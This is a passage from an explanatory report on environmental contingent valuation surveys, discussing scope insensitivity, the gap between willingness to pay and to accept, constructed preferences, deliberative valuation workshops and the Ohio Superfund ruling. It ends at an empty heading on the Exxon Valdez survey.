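One possible remedy is to ask each person several yes/no questions. In the 2020 forest pest study by Giguere, Moore and Whitehead, only the series of votes showed a significant scope effect. Repeated questions give researchers more data, which makes a real effect easier to detect, but they also let respondents compare programmes. A scope effect found this way therefore doesn't show that people would have responded to the amount if they had seen only one programme.

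Better descriptions might help if respondents struggle to picture what they are valuing. Chung reports that charts and similar aids have brought modest improvements, including in surveys about small risks, where insensitivity is also common. In a New Zealand choice experiment on coastal erosion by Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh, some people saw text and still images, while others saw videos of a computer-generated coast. The videos made people slightly more sensitive to the scale of dune restoration but not to the length of a sea wall, perhaps because differences in the wall were harder to see.

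Chung used virtual reality to show the Amazon rainforest to people in London. Between December 2024 and April 2025, participants, most of them students, viewed the forest for nine minutes. Some wore a headset in a room heated to 32°C, with humid air and the smell of wet soil. Others watched the same material on a tablet. Both groups then saw on a satellite map how much forest two programmes would protect, one covering 20% of the Amazon and the other 50%, and put a money value on each. Half of the 246 people in the final sample had to donate one of the two amounts they named, chosen at random, to the conservation charity WWF. The rest answered hypothetically.

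| | Mean WTP to protect 20% | Mean WTP to protect 50% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, hypothetical | £10.34 | £17.53 | 70% |
| Video, real donation | £2.27 | £3.56 | 57% |
| Virtual reality, hypothetical | £12.00 | £21.35 | 78% |
| Virtual reality, real donation | £2.33 | £4.03 | 73% |

The scope elasticities were 0.59 for virtual reality and 0.58 for video, well within the range of earlier studies. Chung concludes that video works as well and costs much less. The difference between the two was not significant, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Virtual reality widened the gap between the two programmes by an estimated £0.87 (95% confidence interval −£1.65 to £3.38), and the average gap was £4.61.

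It is also unclear whether either format made people more sensitive to scope, because no group received only text and still images for comparison. Everyone saw both programmes before naming an amount, and people often pass such internal tests without special equipment. A stricter experiment would show each person only one programme and compare video with an ordinary written description.

The real donations show that people can respond to scope when their own money is at stake. They also show the bias in differences that Fitzgerald warned about. In the video group, the percentage increase was fairly similar for real and hypothetical payments, but protecting the larger area added £7.19 to hypothetical payments and only £1.29 to real donations. Such a survey could therefore give a government a roughly correct percentage increase but still lead it to greatly overestimate how much people would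 actually give for the extra forest.

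## Whether people hold a value before they are asked

If people offer about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, they may not have had a value for the birds until a researcher asked for one. Economists usually assume that people already have preferences and that a good question uncovers them. Many psychologists think people construct an answer on the spot, partly from cues in the question. If the psychologists are right, people have no existing value for the birds that a better questionnaire could measure more accurately.

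### Discovered and constructed preferences

The economist Charles Plott named one version of the first view the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to this hypothesis, people have stable tastes but may not know them until they have tried the goods. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig tested this online in *Preference Discovery*. Participants learned, but they made more errors than the theory predicted.

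Learning of this kind can also stop too early. Someone who overrates birdwatching finds out on her first trip, but someone who underrates it never goes, so she never corrects the mistake. A taxpayer who pays to protect a wetland she will never see, and which therefore has only passive-use value to her, gets almost no experience that could teach her whether protecting it was worth the money.

The psychologist Paul Slovic is a leading proponent of the rival view, that people construct preferences when they need them. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) apply a version of this view to surveys in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* They argue that a respondent who names a dollar amount is expressing an attitude, meaning how much she likes or dislikes something. Attitudes can change with how the thing is described and what she happens to compare it to, but economic preferences should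 not.

Their evidence includes a study in which Kahneman and Ritov asked 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum about public problems, such as pollution that threatened peregrine falcons. Some visitors said what they would pay for a solution. Others rated the problem's importance, their support for the solution or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The researchers ranked 37 problems by the average answer on each scale. The ranking by dollar amount had correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 with the other three rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order.

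This doesn't settle much, because economic theory also predicts that people will pay more to solve problems they think are important. A parallel study of punitive damages is more informative, because nobody who sets a punishment is buying anything. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein showed descriptions of firms that had injured customers to 899 people eligible for jury service. The rankings by outrage, deserved punishment and dollar award were again very similar (correlations of 0.80 to 0.92). But a firm's size strongly affected the dollar awards and had no effect on outrage, presumably because people knew that a large firm would hardly notice a small fine. An answer in dollars can therefore start from a feeling and still take account of how much the money matters to whoever pays it.

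### The gap between paying and accepting

If a respondent has a settled value for the wetland, her WTA should be close to her WTP unless the wetland is worth a large share of her income or is very hard to replace. In practice the two often differ widely. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept* (Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Tunçel and Hammitt in which WTA for environmental goods averaged 6.23 times WTP. Horowitz and McConnell suggested in 2003 that WTP questions might measure preferences while WTA questions do not.

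Hanemann had shown in 1991 that standard theory allows large gaps for goods with poor substitutes. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 and her well-being is:

−40,000/x − L

Here x is the money she has to spend, and L is her loss if developers drain a marsh. If the marsh supplies her village's drinking water, L might be 2/3. She would pay up to $16,000 to save it, since 40,000/24,000 = 1 + 2/3. To go without it, she would need at least $80,000, since 40,000/120,000 + 2/3 = 1. Her WTA is five times her WTP, even though her preferences are consistent.

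For a remote wetland with an L of 0.002, the same formula gives a WTP of $79.84 and a WTA of $80.16. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other spending can make up for a good, is 0.5 in this formula. To make WTA five times WTP for a wetland worth $80, the elasticity would have to be about 0.003. Someone with that elasticity would regard the wetland as almost irreplaceable and yet be willing to pay only $80 for it. Hanemann's explanation therefore works much better for a village's only water source than for most of the goods in these surveys.

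Loss aversion could explain gaps at low values too. If people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, they will demand more to give up even a coffee mug than they would pay for an identical one. Composto, Duncan and colleagues point out in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* that there is no clear evidence that loss aversion comes from differences in people's emotional reactions to gains and losses. Query theory instead attributes such effects to attention and memory. For example, someone asked what she would accept may think first about the wetland, while someone asked what she would pay may think first about her other bills.

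Practice sometimes closes the gap. In 2005 Plott and Zeiler explained the procedure carefully, used an incentive-compatible method and found no significant gap for mugs. But other researchers found gaps when they used similar procedures with different goods and participants, and one team reported that it could not replicate the result. Hanley and Czajkowski note that the gap also appears in market settings, so the hypothetical nature of surveys cannot fully explain it.

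Vossler and colleagues suspected that poor survey design had inflated many of the published ratios of willingness to accept (WTA) to willingness to pay (WTP). Of 45 earlier surveys that compared the two, 91% used only formats other than a single yes/no vote. Open-ended questions can lead people to understate their WTP and overstate their WTA.

In early 2014, 1,048 people in Quebec took a survey in which each voted once on whether to protect more of the province's remote northern wetlands. Some voted on paying a higher annual tax for the extra protection, and others on giving up that protection in return for an annual tax credit. The researchers randomly assigned which question each person answered and the amount of the tax or credit.

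| | WTP (C$ a year) | WTA (C$ a year) | WTA ÷ WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 316 | 55,743 | 177 |
| People who thought the government was likely to take the votes into account (23%) | 874 | 1,033 | 1.18 |

The willingness to accept (WTA) of C$55,743 has a standard error of almost C$600,000, so it is practically meaningless. Support for giving up the protection barely changed as the tax credit rose from C$100 to C$1,500. Among people who thought their votes would count, the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.2 in every model. The margin of error around the estimate of 1.18 runs from about 0.3 to 2.1, which rules out a ratio of six.

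These results show that a large gap is not inevitable, even for a public good that most respondents will never visit. They also fit Hanemann's theory, because respondents cared mainly about water quality, and filters and bottled water are reasonable substitutes. But the researchers could not get a usable WTA estimate for the other three-quarters of the sample, so the survey does not show whether those people had a settled value for the wetlands.

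### When choices and prices disagree

In 1971 Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that people often contradict themselves when they choose between bets and then price them. For example, many people would choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $50 but put a higher price on the second bet, perhaps because naming a price draws their attention to the size of the prize. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and many take it as evidence that people have no stable preferences to measure.

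Kahneman and colleagues describe similar reversals for public goods. Kahneman and Ritov paired seven environmental problems with seven public health problems. When people had to choose which programme to keep, 66% of the choices favoured public health. When other people said how much they would pay for each programme separately, only 41% of those who gave different amounts offered more for public health. In five other pairs, where both problems were of the same type, the two methods gave similar results.

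Kahneman and colleagues think that people judge a problem against others of its kind. Damage to coral reefs seems serious for an environmental problem, while a rise in a rare cancer among the elderly seems minor for a health problem. To test this, they varied which of the two problems people saw first, and told people to consider both when they reached the second. The average amount people offered to pay to address the reef damage was $45 when they saw it first and $59 when they saw it second. The average for the cancer rose much more, from $69 to $109.

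However, choices and prices can also disagree without any change in preference. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) assume that each person has one true value but makes random errors, which may be larger with one method than with the other.

Suppose everyone would pay exactly $80 for the wetland programme. When people name an amount, their errors have a standard deviation of $20, so 16% of them name $100 or more. When they vote, their errors have a standard deviation of $40, so 31% vote yes at a cost of $100. A researcher comparing these percentages might conclude that voting makes people more generous. At $60 she would conclude the opposite, because 84% would name at least that much and only 69% would vote yes.

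O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out how far the results of the two methods can differ if preferences are stable. If errors are equally likely to go in either direction, the shares favouring an option can differ by up to 50 percentage points. If people's true values are also symmetrically distributed and unrelated to their errors, both shares must be on the same side of 50%. They checked 323 earlier experiments on risky choices and 424 newer ones against these limits. Even under the stricter assumptions, they could reject stable preferences in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones.

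Those tests are weak, though, because they use only group totals. The newer data also included choices and valuations from the same people. With these data, and assuming that values and errors follow normal distributions, the researchers rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. In about half of the sets people seemed more cautious when choosing, and in the other half when pricing. Some of these rejections may have occurred because the normality assumption was wrong. Noise therefore explains much of the classic evidence for reversals, but probably not all the disagreement between choices and prices.

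The 66% and 41% for public health are on opposite sides of 50%, so if we treat these averages as a single experiment, they fail the stricter test but pass the weaker one. Noise alone also does not obviously explain why the methods disagreed only when the problems were of different types. Kahneman and colleagues' explanation fits this pattern better. The pattern matters for policy because a survey about one wetland gives respondents nothing from another category to compare it with.

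### Anchoring on the stated cost

When people don't know an answer, their estimates often shift towards a number they have just considered. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and others, who asked people whether the local phone book listed more or fewer doctors than the last four digits of their social security number. People with higher digits then gave higher estimates of the number of doctors. The cost stated in a contingent valuation survey could influence answers in the same way. Kahneman and colleagues think this anchoring explains why yes/no votes usually produce higher values than open-ended questions.

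Simple anchoring, in which the stated cost pulls a respondent's value partway towards it, would distort her answer to a follow-up question but not her first vote. Suppose she would pay $80 and the survey asks about $160. If the question pulls her value halfway to the stated cost, she is now willing to pay $120 and still votes no. If the survey asks about $40 instead, her value falls to $60 and she still votes yes.

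Anchoring does change first votes when people also make random errors. Suppose everyone would pay $80, with errors that have a standard deviation of $40. Without anchoring, 2% vote yes at a cost of $160 and 84% at $40. If each person's value moves halfway to the stated cost, the shares become 16% and 69%. The share voting yes then falls more slowly as the cost rises, which leaves a fatter tail of yes votes at high costs, as in many real surveys. An estimate that depends on this tail will be too high. Free riders, careless answers and real differences in taste can also produce a fat tail, so finding one doesn't prove that people have anchored on the cost.

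Real stakes seem to make people less sensitive to the opening bid. In the Wisconsin experiment on deer permits, the opening bid made a significant difference only to hunters who could not actually buy a permit. Hunters also know what a day's hunting is like, whereas respondents who vote on a series of wetland programmes get practice at answering the questions but learn nothing new about what the wetland is worth to them. If their answers become more consistent, it may be because they remember the first cost they saw.

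### Giving the same answer twice

Researchers repeat surveys to see whether people give similar answers, since a respondent who invents a figure might invent a different one next time. Payne and others had 190 people evaluate five environmental programmes in two sessions, two weeks apart. People stated their willingness to pay in one session and used rating scales in the other. The programmes' rankings were similar across measures, with correlations between 0.67 and 1.

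Individuals are less consistent than group averages. In the risk experiments that O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed, the correlation between a person's choices and valuations was typically at least 0.3 to 0.4. They consider this comparable to the correlations between measurements of the same person's economic preferences or personality at different times.

Stable answers are weak evidence of an economic value because attitudes, like personality traits, can also last for years. Someone who loved birds in 2020 probably still does, and may express this by giving the same figure whenever a researcher asks.

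Differences between people's answers can be stable but arbitrary. When psychologists let people rate the loudness of sounds with any numbers they like, some use large numbers throughout and others small ones, although they presumably hear much the same thing. Suppose one respondent offers $10, $20 and $40 for three conservation programmes, and another with the same income and the same feelings offers $50, $100 and $200. If both gave the same answers a year later, the test–retest correlation would be perfect, but we still could not infer from the fivefold difference what either would give up.

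Kahneman and colleagues found signs of this in the answers about the 37 public problems. Differences between the problems accounted for only 4% of the variation in dollar answers, compared with 8% to 16% for the rating scales. When the researchers replaced each person's dollar amounts with ranks, the share rose to 23%, close to the 26% to 28% for ranked ratings. People agreed fairly well about which problems deserved more money, but not about how much. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in wealth or concern. Kahneman and colleagues say that stated WTP usually correlates weakly or not at all with such characteristics, but accept that nobody has measured how much of the variation is arbitrary.

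Repeating a survey is more informative if something relevant has changed since the first one. When people lose income, their WTP should generally fall, even if they care about the coast as much as before. Loureiro and Loomis found a lower value for the Spanish oil spill after the recession, which fits that prediction, although anger about the spill may also have faded over the three years.

### Which goods people are likely to have values for

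Each of these tests could support either view, depending on the result:

| Test | Result that favours discovered preferences | Result that favours constructed answers |
|---|---|---|
| WTA against WTP | The gap shrinks with practice and is larger for goods that are hard to replace | The gap survives practice, even for small, easily replaced goods |
| Choosing against pricing | The methods disagree no more than random error would predict | The order of preference changes when people see a different comparison |
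| Changing the stated cost | An irrelevant number matters less as people gain experience of the good | An irrelevant number matters just as much to experienced people |
| Repeating the survey | Answers change when incomes or the facts change | Answers change with the wording, but not with incomes or the facts |

People are most likely to already hold a value for goods they use and pay for repeatedly, such as a day's hunting or a familiar beach. Tap water is probably similar, since most people know what it is like to have it and what they would buy instead. People are more likely to construct a value when asked about a species they first hear of in the questionnaire, or a wetland whose loss they would never notice.

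For many goods, people hold only a rough value before they are asked. A respondent may know that she cares more about clean rivers than about a remote marsh, and that she would pay $20 for the marsh but not $2,000, without having a more exact figure in mind. A survey could measure her priorities fairly well even if the stated cost and the order of the questions determined where in that range her answer fell. Reporting only an average of $80 with a narrow margin of error would hide this, because that margin reflects the sample size, not the range of amounts that each person would have found equally reasonable.

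## Deliberative valuation: letting people discuss before they answer

Someone who first hears of the remote wetland from a questionnaire may have only a few minutes to decide what it is worth to her. In deliberative valuation, she learns about it and discusses it with other people before she answers. Some researchers use discussion to help people work out their own willingness to pay (WTP). Others doubt that WTP is the right thing to measure and want participants to decide together what society should do. The sums these discussions produce therefore don't all mean the same thing.

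### Consumers, citizens and things not for sale

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in the 1980s that people have one set of preferences as consumers and another as citizens. His best-known example is a ski resort that Disney wanted to build at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of his students wanted to hike there and many would have enjoyed the resort, but nearly all thought the government was wrong to allow it. Sagoff saw their objection as a judgement about what the country ought to do, which a government should weigh by the reasons for it rather than by how much people would pay.

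Economists can reply that the students' wish to keep the valley wild is a passive-use value, which a survey can measure alongside the value of skiing. But a rich student and a poor one may hold this conviction equally firmly and be willing to pay very different amounts.

Other people refuse to trade nature for money at all, and philosophers call such values incommensurable with money. Economists model the extreme case as a lexicographic preference, named after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then by their second. A person with this preference compares two outcomes by the state of the wetland, and considers her income only if the wetland is the same in both. No payment could make up for losing the wetland, so her willingness to accept (WTA) does not exist, and her WTP is everything she has. In a survey she might vote yes at any cost, or object to the question and answer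 $0, so the same conviction could enter the data as the highest possible value or the lowest.

### What analysts do with protest answers

The share of protest answers, in which people reject some part of the exercise, varies widely between surveys. *Deliberative Monetary Valuation (DMV) in Practice* (Spash, 2007) describes a survey by Kenyon and Hanley about restoring a forest floodplain in Scotland, in which 29% of the 336 responses were protests. In a Nigerian survey by Urama and Hodge, 10% of respondents expressed ethical objections to the trade-off. *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010) compared 254 samples from 157 studies to find which survey features are associated with more protests.

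Analysts often drop the protesters, which assumes that they would have paid the same average as everyone else. Suppose 20% of respondents protest and the others would pay an average of $80 for the wetland. Dropping the protesters leaves the average at $80. Counting them as zeros lowers it to $64, which takes $16 million off the total for a million households. If they refused because they care more than most, both figures are too low. Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014), in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, warn that dropping protesters can bias the sample if they differ from other respondents.

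Spash's more basic complaint is that analysts learn little about how people value nature if they remove everyone who won't trade it for money and then find that the remaining respondents will.

### Market stalls and citizens' juries

MacMillan, Philip and colleagues (2002), in *Valuing the non-market benefits of wild goose conservation*, describe a valuation workshop they call the market stall:

1. Between five and ten people meet for about an hour. A moderator presents the project, explains how people would pay for it and takes questions.
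2. Each person writes down her WTP in private.
3. For a week, participants keep a diary of their thoughts. They can look things up and talk to family and friends.
4. The group meets again to discuss anything unresolved, and each person writes down her WTP a second time.

A citizens' jury is closer to a court. About twelve people spend two or three days hearing and questioning witnesses, and then try to agree on a course of action. Witnesses can speak for future generations or other species, which cannot answer surveys. But juries rarely name a sum of money, and may not want to. Kenyon and Hanley also put the floodplain project to a jury of eleven, and reported that the jurors "did not seem to consider economic criteria important".

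Deliberative monetary valuation is the general name for methods that combine group discussion with a question about money. Spash sorts them by who gives the answer and whether the amount is for one person or for society as a whole. For the wetland, the four kinds of answer might be:

| | Amount for each household | Total for society |
|---|---|---|
| One person answers after the discussion | "I would pay up to $110" | "I think the country should spend up to $40 million" |
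| The group answers together | "A fair payment would be $60 each" | "We agree that the country should spend up to $50 million" |

### Why the sums cannot be added up

Only the first answer, the individual payment, resembles WTP in an ordinary survey. If the participants represent the public, an economist can multiply their average payment by the number of households and compare the result with the programme's cost. Spash doubts that even these payments should be interpreted as WTP, and calls them charitable contributions because they seem to depend more on attitudes than on a calculated trade.

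A fair payment is a judgement about how to share a cost. Someone who would pay $110 herself may think it fair to ask everyone for only $60, because some of her neighbours are poor. A group might set the fair payment at $0 because it thinks the developers should pay, although every member would pay a lot to save the wetland. Multiplying a fair payment by a million households shows how much money it would raise, which may be far from what the wetland is worth to those households.

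A total for society already covers everyone. If three juries each recommend spending $50 million, they have not found $150 million of benefits.

How the group reaches a decision also affects the result. If members vote on an equal payment for everyone, the result will be close to their median WTP, which is often well below the mean. The group's figure can therefore be lower than its members' average even if nobody changed their mind during the discussion.

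James and Blamey ran into these difficulties with a jury of thirteen on the management of national parks in New South Wales. They asked the jury how high a park levy would have to be before the state's public was no better off than under existing policy. This is close to the definition of WTP, except that each juror had to answer for millions of other people. The jury proposed two amounts and chose one by majority vote, but James and Blamey left open what the chosen amount meant.

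### Wild geese in Scotland

MacMillan and colleagues used the market stall to value the conservation of wild geese, which graze on Scottish farmland and damage crops. Households would pay through higher taxes for ten years. The researchers ran meetings for 52 people in eight groups and had a market research company interview another 251 people at home. They compared the meeting participants with the 51 interviewees who had seen the same list of possible payments, from £0.75 to £220 a year.

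| | Interviews | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean amount people would definitely pay | £15.29 | £3.67 | £4.49 |
| Mean amount people would at least probably pay | £23.02 | £12.83 | £8.79 |
| Share of answers that were a definite yes or no | 75% | 55% | 64% |

MacMillan and colleagues suggest that the lower values may be closer to what people would really pay, and that the extra time to think could explain the difference. However, the gap in definite payments already existed at the end of the first meeting, before anyone had gone home to think. Over the following week, 20% of participants raised the amount they would definitely pay and 17% lowered it, so the average hardly changed. One man offered less after watching a programme about tigers in India and deciding that tigers mattered more to his family than geese.

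Interviewees also gave their answers aloud, while meeting participants put theirs in sealed envelopes. One interviewee admitted avoiding the "not sure" options for fear of prolonging the interview. A few large answers could have raised the average a lot, since one person offering £220 adds £4.31 to the mean of 51 people. The difference in definite payments was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain.

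Attitudes to wildlife and geese, membership of environmental groups and household size accounted for about 37% of the variation in answers from the second meeting, compared with 17% in a similar analysis of the interviews. This is some evidence of construct validity. But income, which should matter in theory, had no significant effect in either sample.

### Divers and anglers around the UK

In *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making on values*, Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues (2016) asked divers and sea anglers to value possible marine protected areas. They analysed responses from people who had completed an online survey and later attended a four-hour workshop. At the workshop, participants discussed marine habitats and species for about 40 minutes and then valued four imaginary sites. Next they told each other stories about places that mattered to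 them, and each picked the five most important values from a long list that included freedom and protecting the environment. They then valued four more sites.

The payment was a one-off donation to a local trust. In each round, participants first said how much they would personally give. They then discussed how much it would be fair to ask divers and anglers to donate, and either agreed on an amount or voted.

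| When they answered | Mean amount they would give | Mean fair donation |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey | £8.86 | not asked |
| After discussing habitats | £9.22 | £5.72 |
| After stories and values | £7.28 | £4.30 |

The last figure is 51% below the first, but the two come from different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of discussion on WTP. The amount people would themselves give fell by only 18%. Even that fall is hard to attribute to the stories, since everyone went through the stages in the same order and no comparison group spent the time differently.

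Discussion changed what people paid attention to. In the online survey, the type of seabed made almost no difference to the amounts. In the workshops, nine of the sixteen types became significantly more valuable relative to plain mud. Participants talked about food webs and the damage from trawling, and their support for restrictions on trawling grew. In the final group discussion, they lowered their values for sites with restricted access, partly because they thought it unfair to shut out people who could not afford to go elsewhere. They also bargained over the amounts, with one angler saying, "You've talked me up to £20 but I'm not going up to £40!"

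They showed no sign of becoming more sensitive to the amount of the good. The sites ranged from 1 to 1,000 square kilometres, but size had no significant effect on what people would pay. People would pay more to protect more vulnerable species, but that effect was about the same at every stage.

The number of protests rose. The share of people who said the money should come from elsewhere, such as taxes, was 15% in the online survey, 26% after the session on habitats and 22% after the stories. The researchers excluded anyone who protested at any stage, which reduced the sample from 95 people to 52. If the workshop persuaded some people that a donation was the wrong way to pay, excluding them removed one of the effects of deliberation from the results.

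Kenter and colleagues argue that the group figures may reflect people's welfare better than the individual ones. People who had said the sea did more for their well-being also favoured larger payments, but only in the group stages. Most participants were also more confident in their workshop answers and wanted decision-makers to use them. These signs are encouraging, but neither this study nor the one on geese compared the answers with real payments, so the lower values are not necessarily more accurate.

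### Discussion does not always lower values

Recent trials in China held the discussion online. Chen, Sloggy and colleagues (2025), in *Valuing the cultural services of a forest protected area in Southwestern China*, asked people how much they would pay for the non-material benefits of the Fanjing Mountain reserve, before and after a discussion. The answers moved closer together and the mean fell significantly, but the median did not change, which suggests that the fall came mostly from people who had named large amounts. The lower mean cut the reserve's estimated value to visitors from 520 million yuan a year to 314 million. Many people dropped out before the end, so the researchers corrected statistically for the difference between those who stayed and those who left.

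In *Assessing individual and social values of cultural services of a protected area*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people type their thoughts in chat groups, then asked what they wanted for themselves and what they thought was right for society. The social values were lower, closer together and less dependent on income, though the differences were not always significant. If social values do depend less on income, asking for them would partly address the objection that adding up WTP favours the rich.

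In other studies, values rose. Vargas and Diaz (2017), in *Going along with the crowd?*, divided a Colombian sample and found higher WTP among people who had taken part in a discussion. In Urama and Hodge's Nigerian study, WTP for river management rose after 108 people attended five hours of sessions, spread over five consecutive days, about the harm that irrigation schemes could do. It is not surprising that people offered more after hearing about this harm.

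Discussion can also increase people's support for a programme while reducing the amount they would pay for it. *Addressing awareness gaps in environmental valuation* reports that after discussion, residents near Scotland's Forth estuary were more supportive of large-scale changes to the shoreline and clearer about their priorities, but their WTP fell.

Discussion sometimes leaves researchers unable to estimate a monetary value. Spash describes an experiment on water quality in which Álvarez-Farizo and Hanley asked 24 people to choose first for themselves, then individually on behalf of their community, and finally as a group. When people chose for the community, cost had no significant effect, so the researchers could not calculate willingness to pay. When they chose as a group, the best possible state of the river's ecology rose from fifth priority to first.

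Lienhoop and MacMillan saw something similar in Iceland, where they used the market stall to value wilderness threatened by a dam. They expected time and discussion to help people make the trade-off. Instead, after a week, five people who had previously named an acceptable compensation decided that no amount would be enough. Spash estimates that they were between a fifth and a quarter of those who had answered the compensation question. Dropping such answers as protests would be odd when the workshop was meant to find out what people think after careful reflection.

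### Separating information, time and talk

A workshop gives people more information, more time and other people to talk to. To isolate the effect of talking, researchers need a group that gets the same information and time but thinks alone. Suppose they randomly assign people to three groups and find these averages for the wetland:

| | Mean WTP |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey | $80 |
| More information and time, thinking alone | $65 |
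| The same information and time, with discussion | $60 |

Discussion would account for only $5 of the $20 fall, but someone who compared just the first and last groups would attribute the full $20 to it.

MacMillan and colleagues recommended a test of this kind after their study of geese. Health surveys that let people think overnight have sometimes produced much lower values, so time alone can matter. Lienhoop and MacMillan tried to hold information and time constant in Iceland. But Spash points out that the length of the meetings varied, and that the 62 people in the comparison group came from airport lounges and public parks.

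The cleaner experiments come from political science. Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) randomly assigned several hundred constituents of two US senators to discuss immigration reform online, deliberate about it individually or only receive information about it. They found more benefits from public discussion on several measures. *Reasons and Inclusion* (2008) describes an experiment that separates ordinary discussion from a structured process in which participants must give reasons and include everyone. It compares both with thinking alone, and its outcome is an amount in dollars.

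Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, ran an experiment with residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and nearby towns. Half discussed how towns should share tax revenue before discussing an airport expansion, and the other half discussed the airport first. The researchers questioned everyone between the two discussions, so each half could serve as a comparison group for the other. Opinions changed much more on revenue sharing, which people had thought about less. If that pattern holds for valuation, discussion should change answers most for goods like the remote wetland, where there is also the least outside evidence of whether the new answers are better.

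### Who is in the room and who leads the discussion

People willing to spend an evening discussing wetlands may not be typical taxpayers. Kenyon and Hanley wrote to 500 households to recruit 44 people for their floodplain workshops. Only 5% of the participants gave protest responses, compared with 29% in their survey, perhaps because people who disliked the idea did not attend.

Small groups also give imprecise averages. Suppose that individual WTP has a standard deviation of $120. If 48 people answered independently, the standard error would be about $17. But people who have just talked to each other may give similar answers. With groups of six and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2. The 48 people then provide as much information as 24 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about $24. MacMillan and colleagues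 tested for differences between their groups and found none, but a test on eight small groups could easily miss a moderate effect.

*Deliberative Distortions?* examines three ways that discussion can go wrong. Members may agree because they want to fit in, a group may move towards a more extreme version of its initial view, or a few confident speakers may sway everyone else. Vargas and Diaz looked for these effects and found no evidence of them. But *Exploring group dynamics in deliberative choice experiments*, a study of forests in West Saxony, Germany, reports that a group's initial mix of preferences influenced the range of arguments, how much people considered costs and how much they were willing to pay afterwards. Assigning the same people to different groups might therefore change the result.

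A good moderator can stop one person from dominating, but also has a lot of power. Lienhoop and MacMillan thought that an experienced moderator should remove the influence of dominant speakers "by discrediting incorrect arguments". That is reasonable for factual errors, such as a claim that the wetland has no birds. MacMillan and colagues also wanted moderators to discourage strategic answers, and they considered it strategic to offer a fair share instead of one's maximum WTP. Spash objects that researchers who put people in a group should expect them to talk about fairness. The choice of experts raises a similar problem, because participants who know little about wetlands depend on what the experts tell them.

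It is also unclear what would count as success. In *Deliberately vague or vaguely deliberative*, Wanek, Bartkowski and colleagues (2023) reviewed the empirical studies and found a wide variety of designs and no agreed standards. Researchers have presented lower values, more stable answers and better statistical fit as signs of improvement. Spash complains that they seldom say in advance whether values should rise or fall, so almost any result can look like a success.

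### Several values instead of one sum

Researchers lack a common test partly because they disagree about what discussion is for. Lo and Spash, in *Deliberative monetary valuation*, distinguish two aims, which they call preference economisation and preference moralisation. The first is to help people understand a good and decide what they would give up for it, and the second is to invite arguments about rights, fairness and the public interest. Spash thinks it is a mistake to use moral discussion to defend a number for cost-benefit analysis. If participants reach a figure by debating what is just, it no longer measures the gain to each of them. If they protest against putting a price on nature, the researcher can't claim that they support the price.

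In *Beyond rationality towards reasonableness*, Bartkowski looks to the work of the economist Amartya Sen for a better theoretical basis. Sen argued that people can act on commitments that do not serve their own interests, and that a rational choice is one a person can defend after examining her reasons. On this view, someone who offers $60 because it is her fair share has a good reason for the figure. Her answer therefore deserves respect, but an economist still cannot add it to a neighbour's $110 of personal benefit.

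In 2022, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature for governments, published an assessment of the values of nature that distinguishes three kinds of specific value. A wetland has instrumental value if it filters drinking water, and its birds may have intrinsic value, which does not depend on their use to anyone. The wetland has relational value for an angler whose father taught her to fish there, because it is part of a relationship that nothing else could replace. The assessment covers more than 50 methods, from counting species to surveys and group discussion, and advises governments to choose methods that can detect the values at stake instead of converting everything to money.

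The stories told in the UK workshops show what a single sum leaves out. One diver, an atheist, described an underwater scene as like a cathedral and came out of the water crying. Recording this next to a mean donation of £7.28 gives an official a much better idea of what people would lose. But the official must still compare the diver's loss with that of a trawler crew who would have to fish elsewhere. Likewise, a government that refuses to put all the wetland's values on one scale must still decide whether to spend $50 million on it, and the public may find it harder to see how the government weighed those values.

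## How courts, regulators and statisticians have used the numbers

Settling a damage claim requires a single figure, even if the evidence supports only a range. The largest surveys of passive-use value began as evidence for such claims, after a US court let governments seek money for harm to places that most people never visit. Regulators and statisticians also put figures on nature, but for different purposes, and they count different values.

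### The Ohio ruling

The US Superfund law of 1980 lets governments recover damages from those who release hazardous substances into the environment. Congress left the Department of the Interior to decide how to measure the damage. *Natural Resources* (Breedlove 1999), a report for Congress, explains that the department preferred market prices and allowed claims for existence value only where nobody could determine a use value. Ten states and three environmental groups sued because they thought these rules would understate the damage. Three industry plaintiffs sued for the opposite reason, arguing that contingent valuation did not meet the law's requirement for a "best available procedure".

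In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court sided with the states, holding that governments could recover passive-use losses and that the department could not rely only on market values, even where these existed. The court also accepted contingent valuation if researchers applied it properly and eliminated undue upward bias.

Smith (1994), in *Lightning Rods, Dart Boards, and Contingent Valuation*, points out that the court preferred to base damages on the cost of restoring the resource, unless this was grossly disproportionate to the value people had lost. The ruling therefore did not make surveys the usual measure of damages. Suppose oil fouls the remote wetland and restoring it would cost $50 million. If the lost fishing and birdwatching are worth $2 million, the polluter can argue that restoration costs 25 times the value lost. If a survey finds enough passive-use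 value to bring the loss to $80 million, the polluter can no longer argue that restoration costs too much. A survey can therefore help decide whether a place is restored, even when it doesn't set the amount the polluter pays.

### The *Exxon Valdez* survey

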